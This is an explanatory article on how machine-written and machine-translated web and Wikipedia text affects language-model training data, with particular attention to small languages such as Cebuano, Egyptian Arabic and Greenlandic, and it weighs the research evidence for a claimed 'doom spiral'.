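Removing 97% of the nonsense is a decent result, but chatbot prose is much harder to catch because it lacks the obvious faults. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only the 8% or so of FineWeb that scores well for educational value. The scores come from a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of about 460,000 pages. The rating instructions cover whether a page is coherent, clearly written and useful in school, but not whether it is true. A chatbot's article with false footnotes could easily score higher than an awkward but accurate page by a local historian.

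Training on FineWeb-Edu raised a model's score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, from 33% to 37%. But its filter also cut the share of pages about places, which could matter for villages that few pages mention.

### What Wikipedia supplies

Early language models such as BERT learned largely from Wikipedia and books. Wikipedia is now a tiny part of training sets that run to trillions of tokens, but developers still add it deliberately. Brooks and colleagues call it a standard source because it covers many subjects, its editors maintain standards and its licence is flexible. *The FineWeb Datasets* suggests adding a separate copy because the Wikipedia pages in a general crawl may be badly formatted.

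Developers also use Wikipedia as an example of good prose, as in the rewriting experiments, and to test language models. Shumailov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to measure the damage to their model, and Kang and colleagues used a larger set, WikiText-103, in their evaluation. If chatbots had written the articles in such a test, a model could score well by writing like other chatbots. Both sets date from 2016, so they avoid this problem, but a test that covers more recent events needs newer text.

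The date of a text is one of the few reliable clues to its origin. Shumailov and colleagues argued that data collected before language models were widely used would keep its value, giving an advantage to companies that already have it. The FineWeb dataset records when each page was crawled. A page crawled in 2021 can't contain ChatGPT's prose. But discarding every page crawled after a cut-off date also removes a lot of human writing, since a page crawled in 2026 may contain text a person wrote in 2010, and it leaves out everything written about later events.

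Wikipedia's page histories give much more precise dates. A developer can take an article as it stood in October 2022, or find the edit that added a particular paragraph. But an old date doesn't guarantee a human author, because template bots and machine translation were filling some language editions long before ChatGPT. In those editions, a developer would also have to check the labels on bot accounts and translated pages.

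Old text also can't cover a new species or the latest election, so training sets need a continuing supply of human knowledge. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regular additions of real data among the main remedies. An editor who uses a book to correct an article adds information that may not have been in any model's output, while one who only polishes the wording of a chatbot's article adds very little, though the page history records both as human edits.

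## What has machine-written text done to models of small languages?

Developers who distrust recent English text can use a huge stock of older human writing, but most languages have no such stock. In some of them, bots and translation software supplied a large part of what is online, often years before ChatGPT. Models trained on such text have done poorly in several tests, and discarding the most repetitive pages has sometimes helped. But these models would be weak anyway because there is so little text, and few experiments separate the two causes. There is therefore good evidence for the first step of the "doom spiral" in which AI and Wikipedia are said to have caught small languages, namely that machines wrote much of the online text, but much less evidence for the later steps.

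### Why small languages are more exposed

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorted 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of these have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. Suppose somebody posts 1,000 bad pages of 100 words each. Those pages would make up 0.006% of the text in Icelandic, which has about 1.7 billion words in the dataset, but 20% in a language with 400,000 words of good text.

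The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. *FilBench* (2025) puts Cebuano at over 28 million speakers, yet it isn't among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, while Icelandic is, with fewer than half a million speakers. The six million articles on the Cebuano Wikipedia weren't enough to put it in the top 80, probably because FineWeb2 keeps only one page from each group of near-duplicates.

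Wikipedia's share of the available text also varies by language. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia made up more than half of the training data for models translating some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. It also cites a German team's 2022 finding that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. But these languages may not be typical. In 70% of FineWeb2's language collections, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, and most of those documents are Bible pages. So bad Wikipedia articles could dominate the data for some languages and hardly matter for others.

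Also, few people can check the text. Penedo and colleagues tested their methods on just 14 languages, partly because many of the others lack suitable tests.

### Text translated into many languages at once

Free translation software has been online since 1997. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of its output had accumulated. The team started with 10.9 billion pairs of sentences from Common Crawl that other researchers' software had matched across languages. They joined pairs that shared a sentence, so if "hello" matches "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, the three form a group. This gave them 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

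Of the sentences with a translation, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. This figure doesn't cover the whole web, since only 9.4% of English sentences had a translation. The groups also include originals. If each group has one, about 44% of the sentences are translations in groups of three or more, and people may have made some of them.

Thompson and colleagues inferred that machines had made most of the translations of sentences that appeared in many languages, because these translations were of lower quality. On an automatic quality scale, sentences with a single translation averaged 74.5 and those in eight or more languages averaged 68.3. Far more of the sentences in small languages were this widely translated. Sentences in the ten smallest languages appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest.

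The text people choose to machine-translate is also a problem. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% among sentences with one translation to 40.1% among those with the most. The researchers looked up a sample of these and found that they came mostly from low-effort advice articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. A model of a small language may therefore learn from text that was poor even before translation.

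The evidence is weakest for small languages. The quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and the share of all sentences with a translation is known for only 54 of the 90 languages. Common Crawl finds pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations, which may inflate the count of translated sentences. The pages date from December 2017 to February 2020, so the study includes neither chatbot text nor the output of today's better translators.

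### What auditors found in the datasets

For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers read samples from 205 single-language collections in five large datasets, usually 100 lines from each. In 87 of the collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was. Much of the text labelled Shona in one dataset, mC4, was Kinyarwanda.

Large languages dominated mC4's overall average, which made the poor quality of text in smaller languages hard to see. About 93% of sentences were acceptable when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% were when all the audited languages were weighted equally.

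The worst average came from WikiMatrix, a set of sentence pairs that software had matched as translations by comparing Wikipedia editions. About two thirds of the pairs didn't match. One pair had an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister and a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as the Netherlands'. A translation model trained on such pairs could learn to change facts when it translates.

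The audit didn't measure how much of the text machines had written, and a bot's sentence would have passed if it was in the right language. But it did show that developers had been releasing and using collections that nobody had read.

Sorting text by language still produces errors. FineWeb2 lists 506 million words of Middle High German, which people stopped speaking around 1500, so most of that text must be mislabeled. Penedo and colleagues found that for about a third of the languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the language's typical words. They removed many of these documents.

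### The Cebuano and Waray editions as training text

Researchers have often trained models on unfiltered Wikipedia text because they assumed it was clean. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues believe that Google trained its influential multilingual BERT on the raw Cebuano, Swedish, Dutch and Vietnamese editions, among others (*How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, 2024).

They then cleaned every edition except English as if it were ordinary web text, removing writing in the wrong script, exact copies and near-duplicates. This cut 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters. Cebuano lost 80% of its articles and Vietnamese 58%. Removing exact copies alone cut almost 60% of Yoruba articles, many of which contained only the Yoruba word for "reference".

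To see whether the discarded text had been useful, the researchers trained small models on single editions and tested how well the models sorted sentences by topic, with 1 as a perfect score. They also trained models on random samples with as many articles as the filtered edition.

| Edition | Unfiltered | Filtered | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Waray | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
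| Pangasinan | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Vietnamese | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Acehnese | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Cebuano model improved a great deal after filtering removed four fifths of its training articles, while the Waray model hardly changed. The models trained on filtered text also had a vocabulary built from that text, which may explain part of their lead over the models trained on random samples.

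Tatariya and colleagues credit the Cebuano gain mostly to the removal of bot-written articles, but reduced repetition seems a better explanation. About 1.2 million articles remained after filtering, and only about 50,000 had not been written by Lsjbot, so the bot must have written more than nine tenths of what remained. A model can apparently learn something from a template bot's articles, as long as the training data doesn't repeat the same few sentences millions of times.

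FineWeb2 also removes near-duplicates, but its builders based several of their quality cut-offs on what is normal in each language's Wikipedia. Unless they cleaned the Cebuano edition first, Lsjbot's stubs helped determine what counted as normal Cebuano. The builders noticed a similar problem when they used Wikipedia to list each language's most common words. Some editions contained so much English that English words appeared on the lists.

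### Models trained on Egyptian Arabic

Excluding articles created by bot accounts would remove nearly all of the Cebuano Wikipedia but only 15 articles from the Egyptian Arabic one. In *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) found that one ordinary account had started 88.57% of the Egyptian Arabic articles and a second had started another 7%, mostly by combining simple templates with Google Translate without checking the results. About 46% of the Egyptian Arabic articles had fewer than 50 words.

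In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model separately on three Arabic Wikipedia editions. They gave each model 160 sentences with a missing word, such as "Cairo is the capital of ___", and counted it as correct if the missing word was among its ten best guesses.

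| Edition | Articles | Words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 1.20 million | 259 million | 69 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.62 million | 66 million | 13 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 million | 0 |

The Egyptian edition's extra articles clearly didn't make its model better than the Standard Arabic one. The researchers concluded that template translation harmed the model, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the Egyptian model had a quarter as many words to learn from and the test sentences seem to have been in Standard Arabic. A fairer experiment would train one model on the whole Egyptian edition and another on the same edition without the translated articles. The researchers couldn't do this because nothing in Wikipedia's records marked those articles.

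They did run that kind of experiment on the Standard Arabic edition, where bots have labelled accounts. When they removed 480,000 bot-written articles, 40% of the total, the score rose from 69 correct answers to 73. They present this as a sign that bot text does harm, but the articles were so short that they held only 3% of the edition's words, and a gain of four answers could easily be chance. The result does show that the bot-written articles had not measurably improved the score.

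### The "doom spiral", link by link

According to MIT Technology Review, AI systems learn from badly written Wikipedia pages, people use those systems to translate more bad pages, and the next systems learn from those pages. Speakers may then give up on their language.

Bad pages certainly enter training sets, as anyone can check in the openly published ones. Companies keep their training data secret, but when Tatariya and colleagues tried training a DeepSeek model on small editions, it predicted the text so well from the start that they concluded it had already been trained on it. How much weight companies give to such pages is unknown.

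There is less evidence that models learn the errors. The Cebuano experiment measured harm from repetition, using small models that classified sentences instead of writing them. None of these studies counted how often a model repeats a particular grammatical mistake from Wikipedia. Kevin Scannell, who builds software for endangered languages, argues that the models have no grammar books or dictionaries to correct the text they are trained on. That is a good reason to expect them to copy mistakes, though a model also trained on related languages has some other help.

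Poor tests make this link hard to measure. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that 36% of languages appear in only one test dataset, and that 56% of the combinations of dataset and language rely on translated material. A model that writes like a translation could do well on such a test. The researchers also found signs that models had already seen the questions in PAWS-X, an older test, in 68% of the combinations of model and language they checked.

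In 2025, leading AI systems reportedly couldn't count to ten in Greenlandic. That result is too old to describe current models, and nobody seems to have published the same test for the models of late 2026. It also didn't show that Wikipedia was to blame. Before its clean-up, the Greenlandic edition had some 1,500 articles totalling tens of thousands of words, about the length of a novel, according to MIT Technology Review. A model that had never seen those articles would also have known very little Greenlandic.

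There is separate evidence for each half of the loop in which flawed Wikipedia text makes translators worse and their output goes back into Wikipedia. Kreutzer and colleagues compared 21 languages and found that a translation model tended to do better where its training data was cleaner. People have also filled small Wikipedia editions with uncorrected machine translations. But no one has traced a specific mistake from a Wikipedia page into a translator and out onto a new page.

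Bad pages probably slow a machine translator's progress without reversing it. A spiral should make translators worse over time, but Thompson and colleagues note that machine translation improved dramatically over the past decade, even as its output accumulated on the web. The improvement may have been much smaller in languages like Greenlandic.

The last link, that speakers turn away from their language, is entirely inferred. Trond Trosterud, a linguist who has long warned about badly run editions, told MIT Technology Review, "I find it hard to imagine it will not have consequences." He may be right, but people also stop using a language because of schools, jobs and status, and nobody has measured how much bad text online adds to those pressures.

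### When imperfect text is better than none

Developers of small-language models often have to choose between poor text and almost no text. In Kreutzer and colleagues' comparison of 21 languages, translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of good sentences in the training data and 0.66 with the amount of data. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.) The product of the two, which is roughly the number of good sentences, was the best predictor, at 0.73. So adding a poor collection can help if it brings in enough good sentences, and strict filtering can hurt if it removes too many.

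Removing the Moroccan edition's 742 bot-written articles slightly lowered the scores of most of the simple word models that Alshahrani and colleagues trained on it. The Acehnese edition had only 13,000 articles, and its model did much worse after filtering removed more than half of them.

The result for Acehnese reversed when Tatariya and colleagues adapted XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, instead of training one from scratch. Filtering then raised the topic score by 0.08. On a reading test, all but one of the adapted models did better with filtered text. A model trained from scratch needs as much text as possible, but one already trained on many languages seems to gain more from a small amount of good text. Adapting an existing model is closer to how developers usually build models for small languages. Filtering made little difference when the researchers trained a single model on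 100 editions together.

Some developers now machine-translate training text on purpose. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion tokens of such text across 36 languages. Developers can choose good originals, but the translation system's habitual mistakes will recur throughout the data. The method also requires a decent translation system, which the smallest languages don't have.

### Remedies

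The easiest remedy is to read some of the text. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reading 100 sentences from any collection before using or releasing it, which took their volunteers between two minutes and two hours. In one dataset, people who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable. Such readers would notice text in the wrong language or a page of product codes, but probably not fluent nonsense.

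Automatic filters can remove much of the good text in a small language. When Kreutzer and colleagues used a better language identifier to filter a collection in Lingala, a language of central Africa, the share of text in the right language rose from 8% to 80%. But it also discarded half of the good sentences, and only about 3,000 sentences remained.

Detecting machine translation directly is harder. According to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026), the quality of machine translation in small languages varies so much that detectors trained on one translator or subject often fail on another. Thompson and colleagues suggest the simpler method of looking for text that appears in many languages at once, though this would also catch some good human translations, such as the Bible.

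Alshahrani and colleagues built a public tool that uses details such as edit history to flag translated articles in Egyptian Arabic. They labelled its training examples using rules based on creation date, number of edits and type of editor, so the tool may be better at reproducing those rules than at recognising bad translations.

Speakers of a language can judge its text in ways these filters can't. Native speakers inspected parts of FineWeb2, and a volunteer project called FineWeb-C has been annotating its pages. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that datasets built for one language, often by native speakers, sometimes produced better models than FineWeb2 did.

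Communities can also write new text. If 50 people each wrote 200 words a day for a year, they would produce 3.65 million words, about five times the size of the Moroccan edition in 2023. That would be too little to train a good model from scratch, but the Acehnese result suggests it could be enough to improve a model already trained on other languages.
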